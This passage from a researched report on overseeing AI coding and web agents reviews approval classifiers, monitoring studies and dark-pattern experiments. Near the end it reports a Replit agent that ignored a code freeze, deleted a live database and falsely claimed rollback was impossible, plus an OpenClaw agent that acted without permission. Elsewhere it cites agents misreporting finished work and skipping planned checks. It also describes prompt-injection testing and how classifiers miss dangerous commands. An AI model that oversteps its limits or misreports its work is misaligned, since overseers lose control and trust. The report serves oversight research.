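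Users had also chosen their own mode. Anthropic had told them that auto mode did not replace careful review of high-stakes systems, and anyone who followed that advice would have kept their riskiest work in Manual mode. Serious harm would then be more common in Manual mode even if both kinds of approval worked equally well.

The 52 real cases from March are in one way a more useful test than the tester study's clearly dangerous commands, because they were things an agent had actually tried to do while helping someone. Auto mode's classifier did worse on them, missing 17%, or about nine. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. The set also leaves out any cases that nobody noticed, because Anthropic collected only those that an employee had refused or that someone had flagged afterwards.

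The classifier has since improved. When Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, tested it with synthetic attacks, the classifier missed 12% of them at first and 7% after Anthropic gave it more information about the code and data it was protecting.

Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to test auto mode against prompt injection. The company ran 72 attack scenarios ten times on each of three Claude models, and none of the attacks succeeded. But with permission checks switched off, the success rate against Anthropic's latest models was still only 0.09%, or about two in 2,160 attempts if that figure covers the same three models. Most of the protection in this test therefore came from the models themselves, so the test could show little about what auto mode added.

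In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) welcomed auto mode as better than constant prompts but wanted more independent confirmation. An outside researcher later reported a successful attack on it, according to Willison's *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode* (2026).

### Commands that do not show what they will do

Some dangerous commands look harmless to both people and classifiers. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of "make clean", a common command for removing temporary files. Each project defines "clean" for itself, so the same prompt could appear whether the command deletes only temporary files or the source code and its entire history.

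Wu and colleagues built 102 tasks in which the user asked the agent to run a tool that secretly deleted or overwrote a file. Each task had a harmless version with the same request and command. Harm occurred in 62.7% of the dangerous tasks with auto mode, compared with 71.6% when the same agent model worked without any approval. On a second set of 682 tasks with more varied dangers, the figures were 14.8% and 19.7%. The researchers used other companies' models as both the agent and the classifier, so these are not error rates for the product as Anthropic sells it.

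A stricter reviewer can block too much harmless work. Wu and colleagues' own AI reviewer, given only the conversation and the command, prevented more harm but also blocked 61.8% of the harmless twins. They then ran each command in an isolated copy of the project, without internet access, and showed the reviewer what had changed. Harm fell to 7.8% of the dangerous tasks, and the reviewer blocked only 1% of the twins.

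Wu and colleagues tested the record of changes only on AI reviewers, but it seems likely to help people too, just as the sensor pictures helped the volunteers supervising simulated combat drones. "This command will delete 340 source files" is much easier to refuse than "make clean". But a trial run cannot show what a command would do to an outside service, and a malicious tool might do no harm until the trial is over.

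### Codex and Bedrock Agents

Other companies have put the approval step in different places. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, normally works in a sandbox, a restricted area where it can edit the project and run local commands but has no internet access. It asks for approval only when it needs to do something the sandbox doesn't allow. OpenAI says these requests go to the user by default, but users can choose an AI reviewer instead, as described in OpenAI's *Auto-review*. In Amazon's Bedrock Agents, a service for companies that build their own agents, the developer marks the actions that need confirmation and the person using the agent confirms or denies them, according to AWS's *Get user confirmation before invoking action group function*.

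| | Claude Code, auto mode | Codex, Auto-review | Bedrock Agents, user confirmation |
|---|---|---|---|
| What waits for a decision | Most shell commands, web requests and changes outside the project | Actions that need to leave the sandbox | Actions the developer has marked |
| Who decides | A classifier | A second AI agent | The person using the agent |
| What the decider receives | User's messages and agent's actions | These, plus the agent's visible messages and the results of its actions | The proposed action and its details |
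| What follows a refusal | The agent tries another way; prompts return after 3 blocks in a row or 20 in total | The agent tries a safer way or asks; its turn ends after 3 denials in a row or 10 in the last 50 reviews | The action does not run |

In an example from OpenAI's internal use of Codex, Trębacz and colleagues count 10,000 actions, of which 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and needed no approval. The other 720 would each have interrupted a person under manual approval. The AI reviewer allowed 713 and denied seven. The agent found another way in four of those seven cases and stopped to ask the user in three. In a separate test on synthetic cases, the reviewer caught 90.3% of overeager actions.

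A sandbox limits what an agent can reach without anyone having to judge its actions, so nobody reviews what the agent does inside it. If Codex deletes the wrong file in the project, Auto-review never receives a request. Auto-review gets more information than Claude Code's classifier, so it could check whose job the agent is about to cancel, but an attacker may have planted instructions in the material it reads.

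Bedrock's design suits jobs with a few important actions that someone can identify in advance. AWS's *Implement human-in-the-loop confirmation with Amazon Bedrock Agents* gives the example of an assistant that looks up an employee's remaining leave without asking, but needs confirmation to book three days off. In another version, the employee can correct the dates on a form before submitting it, for instance if the leave starts on a Sunday. The employee already knows when they want to be away and may see only one such prompt in a month. A programmer supervising a coding agent sees prompts much more often and doesn't already know what each action should be.

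### Where this leaves the person

In auto mode, risky actions still wait for approval, but a model gives it instead of a person. By Baum and Laux's definition, no human is in the loop for an ordinary action. A person who is watching may still be on the loop, able to veto actions. However, Anthropic promotes auto mode as a way to leave agents running for hours, and a person who is away keeps command authority but cannot veto individual actions.

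A user can tell Claude "don't push", meaning not to send its changes to the shared copy of the code, and the classifier will then block attempts to do so. But the classifier rereads the conversation for each check, so the block can lapse if Claude Code drops the instruction when it condenses a long conversation to save space. Anthropic recommends a "deny" rule in the settings for anything that needs a firm guarantee.

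Users can also restore human approval for selected commands with an "ask" rule. Under the documented order of checks, those commands then go to the person instead of the classifier. Judging by the tester study, the person would protect the user less well than the classifier unless they reviewed commands much more carefully than the testers did.

Asking for a prompt does not guarantee that kind of attention. A third group in Yan's experiment wrote standing rules for four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting something, and chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules. When overreaching actions came up as prompts, they approved 133 of 199. This group blocked about 40% of the overreach, the least of the three groups.

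Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. That advice is hard to reconcile with its finding that human reviewers caught one dangerous command in seven, unless personal review means more than answering the same prompt. Before approving the deletion of a database, for example, an engineer could check which services use it, confirm that a backup exists and try restoring from it. That might take an hour, which is reasonable for one command a month but impossible for hundreds of prompts a day.

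## Developers who stop approving and start interrupting

Many programmers had stopped approving individual commands before auto mode replaced approval prompts as the default. They let the agent run and stepped in when they wanted something changed, moving from per-action approval to monitoring with a veto. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) tracks this shift among Claude Code users in late 2025 and early 2026.

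### More auto-approval and more interruptions

Anthropic grouped people by how many sessions they had run. Those with fewer than 50 let the agent work without any manual approval in roughly 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the figure was over 40%. Interruptions also rose, from 5% of turns among people with about 10 sessions to around 9% among experienced users. A turn begins when the agent starts work and ends when it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user.

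Anthropic's explanation is that people who approve every action can correct the agent at the approval prompt, so they rarely need to interrupt it, while people who have turned off the prompts have to interrupt it to do so.

Some arithmetic suggests that this is only part of the story. Suppose that experience changes nothing except how often people turn off the prompts, and that both kinds of session have equally many turns. Let a be the percentage of turns that users interrupt when they are approving actions, and b the percentage when they are not. Then

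0.8a + 0.2b = 5 for new users, and

0.6a + 0.4b = 9 for experienced users,

which gives a = 1 and b = 21. People would have to interrupt 21 times as often with the prompts off. That is possible, but it seems more likely that something else changed too. Anthropic suggests that experienced users take on harder tasks, which need more human input.

They may also have been different from the start. The comparison includes only people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by mid-February 2026 had averaged about five a day. Someone who uses an agent that much may have been comfortable leaving it alone even in their first week.

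### Forty-five seconds or forty-five minutes

The median turn lasted about 45 seconds. That leaves little to monitor, because a person can wait for the turn to end and read the result before sending the next message. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), a later study of about 400,000 sessions, found that each message set off about ten actions on average. At ten actions in 45 seconds, the agent would act every 4.5 seconds, so a person who needs 10 seconds to stop it would let about two more actions through. This estimate is rough because it combines a median from one study with a mean from another.

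Overseeing the longest turns is a different job. By early January, one turn in a thousand lasted more than 45 minutes, up from less than 25 minutes in the autumn. The figure fell somewhat after mid-January, while the number of users was doubling. At one action every 4.5 seconds, a 45-minute turn would contain 600 actions, and it would exceed Bainbridge's half-hour limit for watching a quiet display. Most people will do something else in the meantime, and if the agent makes a wrong assumption in the second minute, it can build 40 minutes of work on it before they return.

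In *SWE-chat*, Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern outside Anthropic's own data, in sessions they collected from open-source programmers who had agreed to publish their logs. The median Claude Code turn lasted about 20 seconds, and one in a thousand lasted 55 minutes or more. Users interrupted 4.5% of turns.

### Why people press stop

Anthropic had Claude read 500,000 interruptions and 500,000 completed turns and group the reasons for stopping. These were the most common:

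| Why people interrupted the agent | Share | Why the agent stopped itself | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| To supply missing technical context or corrections | 32% | To offer a choice between approaches | 35% |
| The agent was slow, stuck or doing too much | 17% | To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% |
| They had enough help to carry on alone | 7% | To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% |
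| They wanted to take the next step themselves | 7% | To ask for missing passwords or access | 12% |
| They had changed their requirements | 5% | To get approval before acting | 11% |

Most of the listed interruptions kept the work on course or saved time. Some happened when nothing had gone wrong, such as when the user had seen enough to finish the job alone.

The list doesn't include preventing a dangerous action, but the listed reasons account for only 68% of interruptions, and Anthropic notes that the list is not exhaustive, so danger could explain some of the rest. Some interruptions counted as corrections could also have prevented dangerous actions. For example, a user who stops the agent and tells it to use the test database instead of the live one has supplied missing context, and may also have prevented serious damage.

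Dangerous actions may also be too rare to appear on the list. In a separate sample of nearly a million actions by agents that other companies had built on Claude, only 0.8% appeared irreversible. A monitor may also be too late to stop an irreversible action, as with the permanent deletions on the laptop. Interrupting works better against failures that develop over many actions, such as when an agent misreads a goal or keeps retrying something that can't work.

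The interruption rate, like the rejection rate for permission prompts, doesn't measure how many failures people missed. In 1,000 turns, experienced users interrupt about 90 times, and about 29 of those interruptions (32%) supply context or corrections. Those 29 would cover nearly every mistake if the agent made 30, but only a tenth if it made 290. Measuring the misses requires knowing how many failures there were, as with the planted commands that most of Anthropic's professional testers approved.

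Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, give a fuller picture of what people notice, though with the same gap. They searched 20,574 sessions for moments when a developer objected to something the agent had done, and found 16,118. In 38% of these episodes the agent had broken an explicit instruction, in 27% it had misread the request, and in 23% it had misreported its own work, for instance by announcing that a feature worked when it didn't. (An episode could count more than once.)

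In about nine in ten episodes, the developer lost only effort or trust. Eleven episodes caused damage that was hard to reverse. In most of these, an agent did something it had no authority to do, such as rewriting a project's history and deleting work that the developer had not yet saved to it. The developers noticed these failures only after the damage was done.

Users make most of their objections after the agent has finished a turn. In the sessions that Baumann and colleagues studied, users corrected the agent, rejected its work or reported a failure after about 46% of their prompts, roughly ten times as often as they interrupted. Much of what looks like monitoring is therefore a series of short reviews. Reviewing the work afterward instead of monitoring it hardly matters for a 20-second edit that the user can undo, but it matters a lot if the agent has just sent an email.

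### Questions from the agent

Claude Code also stops on its own to ask for clarification. On the most complex tasks, it did this more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and more often than people interrupted it. Like an approval prompt, a question pauses the work until the user answers.

Such questions are particularly useful for preventing misread goals. In 44% of the misread requests that Tang and colleagues found, the developer left out something important and the agent filled the gap with a plausible guess. One developer asked for pagination, meaning separate pages to click through, and got a page that scrolled forever, which a single question would have prevented.

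But an agent asks only when it recognises its uncertainty. If it is confident in the wrong interpretation, it will carry on, and if it is following a prompt injection, it has no particular reason to check with its user. Anthropic concedes that Claude may stop at the wrong moments or ask unnecessary questions, and that features such as planning before editing may affect the count.

Baumann and colleagues found far fewer pauses. Claude Code asked for clarification in only about 3% of turns, less often than users interrupted it. Their figure is an average over all tasks, most of them probably simple, and open-source programmers who publish their logs may not be typical. The disagreement is still large enough that developers should check how often the agent asks questions in their own work before relying on those questions as a safeguard.

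### What developers say they watch

Logs can show when someone pressed a key but not whether they were looking at the screen beforehand. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) asked 17 experienced developers how they oversee agents. The developers rarely watched an agent work. Most never chose to read its reasoning, and those who did usually skimmed it. The developers noticed trouble from indirect signs, mainly a run or conversation that had gone on too long.

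This fits the 17% of interruptions for slow or excessive work. Developers can easily keep an eye on the clock while doing something else, and that will let them notice an agent that is stuck, but not one that quickly deletes the wrong folder and reports success.

When they did step in, some couldn't steer the agent back on course and had to stop it, rewrite the instructions and start again. The developers put more of their effort into the time before and after a run. Beforehand, they wrote plans with the agent, listed things it must never delete, and cut large tasks into small pieces, which finished quickly and left less to monitor. Afterwards, they reviewed the result, often taking a sensible plan or passing tests as signs that the code was right.

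The developers checked more when more was at stake. One read every line of code that would go into a larger system, while another was happy to let the agent "run wild" on a prototype. Twelve of the 17 worked at Microsoft, the researchers' company, and the interviews were in July and August 2025, when developers typically gave agents smaller jobs than they do now.

*Let the Agent Do It?* asked similar questions a year later, in interviews with 18 software practitioners and a survey. Of the 107 people who answered the questions about oversight:

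- 69% interrupt, redirect or stop the agent when necessary;
- 52% check the result at the end;
- 51% set limits beforehand;
- 40% let the agent run with little active monitoring.

Many people do several of these. At least ten respondents must have chosen both interrupting the agent and leaving it largely alone, presumably for different jobs. Seventy per cent said they watch more closely when the work is important or risky, and 32% relax once an agent has proved reliable. Time pressure can override these habits. One interviewee who had three hours to deliver something said they read none of the code and shipped it once it passed a test.

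The agent's visible reasoning is among the first things developers skip, and 42% sometimes do so because of time pressure, fatigue or the volume of text. *The Oversight Fallacy*, by Passi and Singh, cites an experiment in which a team of five agents exchanged 90 messages, totaling 7,230 words, when asked which two US presidents' birthplaces are farthest apart from west to east. Reading all the messages would take most people about half an hour.

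### One fly for the whole group

Passi and Singh's July 2026 report draws on fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory, where biologists and computer scientists test agents on ordinary research tasks. The team sets a task, runs the agent, and then examines the results and logs, rather than watching the agent continuously.

One task was to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and with it off. The agent should have calculated an average for each fly and then averaged across the group, but it used a single fly to represent them all. That fly happened to move at nearly the average speed, so the answer fell within the accepted range. The team discovered the shortcut only when it reviewed how the agent had reached its answer. Someone watching for a strange result or a long delay would have had no reason to stop the agent.

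In another task, the agent had to work out when each of a fly's legs was on the ground and when it was swinging forward. The lead researcher's quick check was a plot of the left and right front legs over two seconds. A walking fly moves them alternately, so one line should rise as the other falls. If the lines don't alternate, the researcher can tell that something has gone wrong without reading the agent's log.

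This is about as good as selective supervision gets, and it depends on knowing how flies walk. It can still miss errors that leave the plot looking plausible. For example, some programming languages count from zero and others from one, and an agent that overlooks this when moving data between them can shift every label by one video frame.

### Watching selectively or watching less

Anthropic interprets its figures to mean that experienced users stop checking every step and instead monitor the agent and intervene when it matters. Its later study offers some support. Users made about 70% of the decisions about what to do and left about 80% of the decisions about how to do it to Claude. Claude took about 12 actions per message from people it rated as experts, compared with five for novices. When a session ran into trouble, experts still reached a verified success 15% of the time, compared with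 4% for novices.

That last comparison is weaker than it looks because Claude rated people's expertise partly by whether they tended to correct it, so catching its mistakes made someone more likely to count as an expert. Claude also did the sorting in the February study, and privacy rules prevented Anthropic's staff from reading the sessions to check it. Both studies cover one company's agent, used mostly for software, where people can test the result.

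The less flattering interpretation is that people simply get used to the agent and pay less attention. A third of respondents in *Let the Agent Do It?* admitted that they had become less careful about permission requests, and people tend to under-report that sort of thing. In Anthropic's sample of agents built by other companies, humans appeared to be involved in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on the most complex. Mitchell and colleagues go further and argue that supervising wears down the abilities it requires, or in their words, "Oversight degrades the overseer." (Passi co-wrote that paper as well as the developer interviews and the laboratory study, so these are not three independent voices.)

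More frequent interruptions don't show which of the two explanations is right, because they depend on how often the agent needs help as well as on how closely people watch. Among Anthropic's own staff, interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session between August and December 2025, while Claude's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. The staff may have been paying less attention, or Claude may have needed less correction.

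Whether approving or monitoring works better probably depends on the failure. People who stop approving and start interrupting still catch many failures that are slow, visible and annoying, and may catch them sooner because they are no longer busy answering prompts. But they can no longer refuse a fast, irreversible command before it runs. Judging by how the professional testers answered their prompts, most people used that chance poorly anyway. Anthropic concludes that regulators should not require approval for every action, a rule that would also make its product less convenient. Its data give reason to doubt that such a rule would achieve much, but they don't show that monitoring catches more.

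The people in the February study had also chosen to stop approving actions, usually after some practice. Since Anthropic made auto mode the default in August 2026, beginners have started without most approval prompts. The classifier gives them some protection, but they have had less time to learn what a normal run looks like and therefore when to interrupt one.

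## Four ways of overseeing a web agent, compared

The programmers in Anthropic's data chose when to stop approving actions, so the figures reflect both the effect of the arrangement and the habits of the people who chose it. In *Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared four oversight designs more directly, in an experiment where 48 people oversaw an agent that operates a web browser by clicking and typing.

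Web agents also face a danger from the people who design the pages they visit, some of whom want things that visitors would rather not give. Coding agents mostly avoid this danger because they spend much of their time on their users' own files.

### What each design asked of the person

In the first design, the agent worked alone and prompted the person only at risky steps. In the second, the person confirmed every action, as under consent in the drone experiments. In the third, the person supervised a plan shared with the agent. This is closer to command authority, because the person settles the plan and leaves the individual clicks to the agent. In the fourth, the person controlled both the plan and the steps.

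The experimenters planted three kinds of hazard: requests for private data that the task did not need, prompt injections, and manipulative page designs (dark patterns). Suppose an agent is buying a museum ticket and reaches a form with a field for the buyer's date of birth, which the museum doesn't need. Each way of overseeing the agent gives the person a different chance to notice the field.

| Design | How the person could learn of the request |
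|---|---|
| Prompts for risky steps | From a prompt, if the system classes filling in that field as risky; otherwise by watching the screen |
| Confirmation of every action | From one of many prompts to fill in a field |
| Shared plan | Beforehand, if the plan lists the details the agent will give; otherwise by watching the screen |
| Plan and step control | From the plan or from a prompt |

Besides plans and confirmations, *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) recommends a pause or takeover button for pages that change while the agent is working.

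### Fewer risky actions, but not much better correction

Chen and colleagues separated two outcomes that a single success rate would have hidden. Exposure is how often the agent did something problematic in the first place. Correction is how often the person managed to intervene once the problem was visible. If E is the share of tasks with a problematic action and C is the share of those that the person corrects, then the share that goes uncorrected is

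E × (1 − C).

The choice of design affected users' exposure to problematic actions more reliably than their ability to stop them. Problematic actions arose less often under the two plan-based designs, but users did not get correspondingly better at stopping those that remained. The paper's abstract gives no percentages for either outcome. A secondary summary reports exposure of 60.4% and 74.5% under the plan-based designs and 88% or more under the other two, but these figures are unconfirmed and best treated as a rough guide.

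These figures are rough, but they show why exposure matters. Suppose people corrected half of the visible problems under every design. Then about 30% of tasks would end with an uncorrected problem at the lower plan-based rate of 60.4%, compared with 44% at a rate of 88%. To match that 30% without a plan, people would have to correct 66% of the problems. These correction rates are invented, but lower exposure would help whatever the true rate was, as long as the plan didn't make people worse at correction.

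Correction rates are also hard to compare, because the experimenters could measure correction only where a problematic action had occurred. For example, if 90 such actions occurred without a plan, 50 obvious and 40 subtle, and people stopped 40 of the obvious ones and 5 of the subtle ones, the correction rate would be 50%. If a plan prevented 30 of the obvious ones, equally alert people would stop 16 of the remaining 20 and the same 5 subtle ones, which is 21 out of 60, or 35%. The plan would appear to make people less vigilant, although it had only removed easy cases. If plans mostly prevent subtle problems, they would instead appear to make people more vigilant.

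The hazards were also tied to particular tasks. If one kind of hazard appears only in a shopping task, for example, we can't tell whether people missed it because of the hazard or because of the task. With 48 participants, the study provides useful evidence that plans reduce exposure, but it can't support a ranking of the designs for each hazard.

Participants did not rate any one design best on every subjective measure. The clearest differences were in how much they trusted the agent, and these differences depended on the context.

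### What a plan can settle in advance

One plausible explanation is that a plan affects what the agent will try to do on a page before it gets there. If the plan is to buy one ticket as a guest and give only an email address and card details, the agent has less reason to create an account or fill in a date of birth. Once the agent is on the page, the plan does little to help the person see what is happening.

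*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested the two stages, planning and execution, separately. In a simulation, 248 people used an assistant for six everyday tasks, such as setting alarms and exchanging currency. Some could edit the plan, some could check and change each action, some could do both, and some could do neither.

In one job, the plan put two currency trades into a single step, so the assistant carried out only one. Nobody succeeded without access to the plan, even when they could check each action. Among those who could edit the plan, 10% to 13% succeeded. In another job, the plan for a trip to Japan was correct, but the assistant tended to pick an itinerary that didn't match the request. Editing the plan didn't help, but checking the actions raised success from about 5% to about 22%. Each kind of oversight helped when it covered the stage where the error occurred,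 though most people still failed.

Editing also made the three plans that were already correct slightly worse on average. In the alarm task, it reduced the success rate from roughly 92% to 79%. When the original plan was flawed and participants couldn't edit it, between 79% and 97% of them trusted it. The assistant ran on GPT-3.5, which was already old when the study appeared, so its success rates are weak evidence about current agents, though people's willingness to trust a plausible plan may have changed less.

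Dhanorkar and colleagues count planning with an agent as a form of oversight, but some software developers are similarly willing to accept plans without reviewing them closely. Six of the ten practitioners interviewed for *WAYPOINT* (Felder, Cena and Chen, 2026) said they skimmed plans, limited their reading time or just passed them through. Five had accepted plans they did not fully understand. One described answering an agent's repeated requests for confirmation with "Enter, Enter, Enter, yes, yes, yes". Claude Code users reject 39% of plans, but they presumably review some of the plans they accept in the same way.

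An accepted plan doesn't bind the agent either. Felder and colleagues asked 16 developers to review plans for new features in a bookmark manager, once with the ordinary plan mode of Claude Code or Codex and once with a tool that listed the plan's assumptions, decisions and checks separately. Agents then carried out the plans with nobody watching. The researchers traced what happened to the requirements that reviewers had added:

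- with ordinary plan mode, the agents followed 11 of 18;
- with the new tool, they followed 31 of 33.

The two sets of requirements differed, so the tool may not explain all of the difference in results. The omissions under ordinary plan mode are still worrying, because six of the seven neglected requirements were for tests, final checks or delivery in small stages. One developer had asked the agent to compare the finished work with every requirement in the original request. The agent put this in the plan but never did it. All the finished versions passed the researchers' tests of the required behaviour, including one that lacked the planned web and mobile changes.

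Review took 18 minutes on average with the new tool, compared with 8 without it. Developers using the tool were more willing to let the agent proceed, but they scored no better on a quiz about the code and the plan. Their confidence may have been justified, since they had asked for more tests and corrected more of the required behaviour, but it could equally have come from the tool's orderly layout.

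### Why risky steps look routine

Chen and colleagues found that people intervened when they could recognise that a moment needed their judgement, and that having a control was not enough by itself. Filling in a date of birth is ordinary on the web, and an agent does it with the same clicks and keystrokes as filling in a name, so someone who expects the agent to fill in forms will see nothing unusual.

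Private information is particularly easy to overlook because the text that reveals it may be accurate, polite and useful. In Zhang, Guo and Li (2024), *Privacy Leakage Overshadowed by Views of AI*, 300 people each wrote a message or social media post for an imagined situation and then compared it with an agent's version. In one situation, a therapist was posting on Facebook about recovery treatment, and the agent's post revealed details of a patient's progress. The researchers had selected agent responses that leaked private information, and they did not mention privacy until participants had made their choice.

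Nearly half the participants (48%) preferred the agent's version or thought both were good. Harmful disclosure would have risen from 15.7% with people's own drafts to 38.4% if only those who preferred the agent's version had used it, and to 55.0% if those who liked both had used it too. Participants rated the harm themselves afterwards, so many had chosen text that they considered harmful once someone pointed out the leak. Most had been judging other qualities, such as whether the message sounded personal or catchy. Only 28.3% kept their own, less revealing draft and mentioned privacy as a reason.

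An approval prompt that showed the whole message would not have solved this. The participants had read the text alongside an alternative, which is more than most prompts provide. The study used older models and imaginary situations, but a current agent's leak could be just as easy to miss if the rest of the message reads well.

An agent's mistakes can look routine even without a hostile page. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) observed 12 technology company employees using Magentic-UI, a research system that combines many of these controls. The user can edit the plan before it runs, follow a list of actions beside the live browser, and take over the browser at any time. The system also asks for approval before irreversible actions.

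One task was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual aquarium passes instead of daily tickets. Ten of the 12 completed attempts gave a wrong answer. In the most common error, which occurred six times, the agent couldn't find the child's price and estimated it. Three people noticed, but none of them got the right answer. The agent also assumed that the family lived outside Washington state. Only two people spotted that, one because the system prompted them and the other because they were watching at the right moment. Another person saw that the agent was not using the official website and decided to trust it anyway.

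The participants were supervising three tasks at once, which makes the result less surprising but also more realistic. None of these errors involved an irreversible action, so an agent that asks for approval only before irreversible actions would not have asked about them. Confirming every action might have shown participants the guessed price, but it would have been easy to miss among dozens of clicks and scrolls.

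### Watching an agent on manipulative pages

People often fall for dark patterns when they browse for themselves, so an overseer starts with some of the same weaknesses. In the human tests for *DECEPTICON* (2025), dark patterns succeeded 33.4% of the time on tasks taken from real websites. Urgent messages worked 13.8% of the time, while obstruction, such as making an option hard to reach, worked 47.4% of the time.

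*Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared the same people browsing on their own and overseeing an agent. The researchers built 16 websites, each with one dark pattern. Twenty-two people, who did not know what the study was about, completed eight tasks themselves and oversaw OpenAI's browser agent, Operator, on the other eight. Chen and Zhang worked on both this study and the four-design experiment, and Zhang led the privacy study, so the three studies are not independent.

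The oversight was simulated. Participants watched a recording of Operator at work, with its written plan in one panel and its actions in another. They could pause the video to consider what Operator was doing. Letting the video continue counted as approval, and skipping the task counted as a veto.

On average across the 16 tasks, people avoided the manipulation 72% of the time when working alone and 85% of the time when overseeing Operator. The paper reports that oversight helped in 14 tasks, but in four of those everyone avoided the manipulation in both conditions. Avoidance rose in the other ten and fell in the remaining two tasks. Only about 11 people did each task in each condition, so one person's choice changes a task's avoidance rate by about nine percentage points.

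The averages also include successes that were due to Operator rather than the overseers. In an earlier phase with no human overseer, Operator avoided 11 of the 16 manipulations and stopped to ask the user about the other five. Those five are a better test of what the overseers added.

| Dark pattern | Avoided when working alone | Avoided when overseeing Operator |
|---|---|---|
| Setting that assumes consent, such as a ticked box | 33.3% | 80.0% |
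| Confusingly worded question | 45.5% | 81.8% |
| Forced communication or disclosure | 25.0% | 50.0% |
| Disguised information | 20.0% | 33.3% |
| Optional registration that looks compulsory | 40.0% | 25.0% |
| Average of the other 11 | 89.9% | 98.4% |

Overseers avoided the five difficult patterns 54% of the time on average, compared with 33% when working alone. They did well with ticked boxes and confusing questions, but three-quarters of them let Operator register for an account it did not need. One participant working alone explained that some websites require an account before you can post, and the trick works because many do.

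Much of the improvement came from caution rather than from recognising the manipulation. Participants often skipped a task when Operator did something unexpected, such as accepting terms and conditions without scrolling through them. Skipping counted as avoiding the dark pattern and had no downside for them in the study, but someone who needs to buy a ticket can't keep leaving ticket sites.

The results are harder to apply to live monitoring because participants watched a recording. They could pause the video, so they never had to intervene before the agent's next click. But they could not untick a box or tell Operator to continue as a guest, as a real user might have done. The study is therefore better evidence of whether people recognise these problems than of whether they can stop them in time.

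Overseeing also narrowed what people looked at. When overseeing, they reported noticing no dark pattern in 66% of cases, compared with 59% when they did the tasks themselves. Several looked only at the product that Operator had selected. One said, "I did not even see other ones," and another realised on returning to the website that the chosen bin bags might be too small. Eight people described switching between the two panels and often missing actions. Thirteen had to guess why Operator had made a choice, because the interface showed its actions but not its reasons.

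Participants were happy to let the agent fill in forms and search through settings, but they wanted to make decisions about money themselves. When there were several reasonable products, some wanted Operator to show them the options instead of picking one and asking for confirmation. This would give them a real decision to make and let them see the products Operator would otherwise have rejected.

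Dark patterns need a more specific warning. "Create an account?" sounds routine unless the prompt adds that the site lets you continue without one. The agent can add that only if it recognises the trick. None of the six agents that Tang and colleagues tested explicitly recognised more than six of the 16 dark patterns, and recognition did not always help. Claude 3.7 noticed an extra item in its shopping cart and went to the checkout anyway. Newer agents may recognise more, but a person who relies on their warnings will still miss any trick the agents treat as routine.

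## Agents that deleted data against instructions: Replit in 2025 and OpenClaw in 2026

The people in those web experiments had controls that worked, such as a pause button or a plan they could edit. Jason Lemkin and Summer Yue relied on instructions telling their agents to ask before changing anything, which is a weaker control. Lemkin's agent deleted a live database, and Yue's deleted more than 200 emails.

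### Replit and the code freeze

Lemkin founded SaaStr, a community for people who run software companies. In July 2025 he was building an app for it on Replit, a platform where users describe what they want in ordinary language and an AI agent writes the code. According to SaaStr's *Replit's new release address most of the challenges we hit vibe coding*, after nine days and more than 100 hours of work, the agent deleted the app's production database, which contained the live data. The database held 1,206 records of executives and at least 1,196 company profiles.

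The project was under a "code and action freeze" meant to prevent any change to live systems, according to Fortune's *AI coding tool Replit wiped database called it a catastrophic failure* (2025). heise online's *Artificial intelligence* reports that a file of standing instructions also required the agent to show every proposed change first and make none without explicit permission. Lemkin had repeated the warning eleven times in capital letters, but the agent kept changing code.

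Then a query made the database look empty, and the agent ran "npm run db:push". A command with that name usually alters a database's structure to match the code. By the agent's own account in 80 Level's *AI coding tool deletes months of work for developer*, Lemkin objected immediately, but it was already too late.

The agent then falsely reported that it had destroyed every version of the database and that a rollback was impossible. In a post on 18 July, reproduced in LatestLY's *Replit AI goes rogue*, Lemkin wrote that the rollback had worked. The Stack's *Vibe coding CEO deletes production database* pointed out that Replit's quick-start guide already described a rollback that covered database changes. The agent had no access to Replit's internal documentation on backups, which may explain the error. SaaStr thinks the false report nearly prevented the recovery.

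Lemkin had used command authority by declaring the freeze, but nothing in Replit's software enforced it, so it depended entirely on the agent's compliance. The agent could write to the live database because development and production shared a database, which Lemkin had not expected.

If the software had held every change until Lemkin accepted it, he would probably have caught this one. A reviewer can learn as little from "npm run db:push" as from "make clean", but during a freeze a reviewer should reject every change, whatever the command does. The main risk would have been approval fatigue after 100 hours of prompts.

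Monitoring could not save the data once the command ran. But the agent had earlier made unauthorised changes, which showed that it wasn't obeying the freeze. A monitor who took those changes seriously could have cut the agent off from the live database, provided they knew the agent was connected to it.

### What Replit changed

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion "unacceptable" on 20 July, in a post quoted by NDTV. He promised Lemkin a refund and said that Replit had begun separating development databases from production ones. The company was also working on a mode that would let users plan with the agent without it changing anything. SaaStr welcomed the changes but doubted that the planning mode would enforce a freeze.

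According to Replit's *Development and production*, the agent now can't modify the production database and reads live data from a read-only copy. It can still restructure the development database, and publishing the app applies those changes to the production database. Replit first flags any change that could remove data, lets the user test the app on a copy of the database with the changes applied, and waits for approval.

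This combines an enforced limit with one approval prompt at a natural stopping point. The prompt appears rarely and shows a consequence, so the user has a better chance of catching a mistake than someone approving hundreds of raw commands. But the user still has to understand the question. If the agent renamed a column and the user doesn't confirm that it was a rename, Replit drops the column's data.

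### OpenClaw and the lost instruction

OpenClaw is an AI agent that people run on their own computers and direct through chat messages. Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, works on getting AI systems to do what people intend. The agent had performed well for weeks on her small test inbox, according to TechBriefly's *OpenClaw AI agent ignores instructions wipes 200 emails for Meta director* (2026). In February 2026 she connected it to her main inbox and asked it to suggest what to archive or delete, adding, "don't action until I tell you to."

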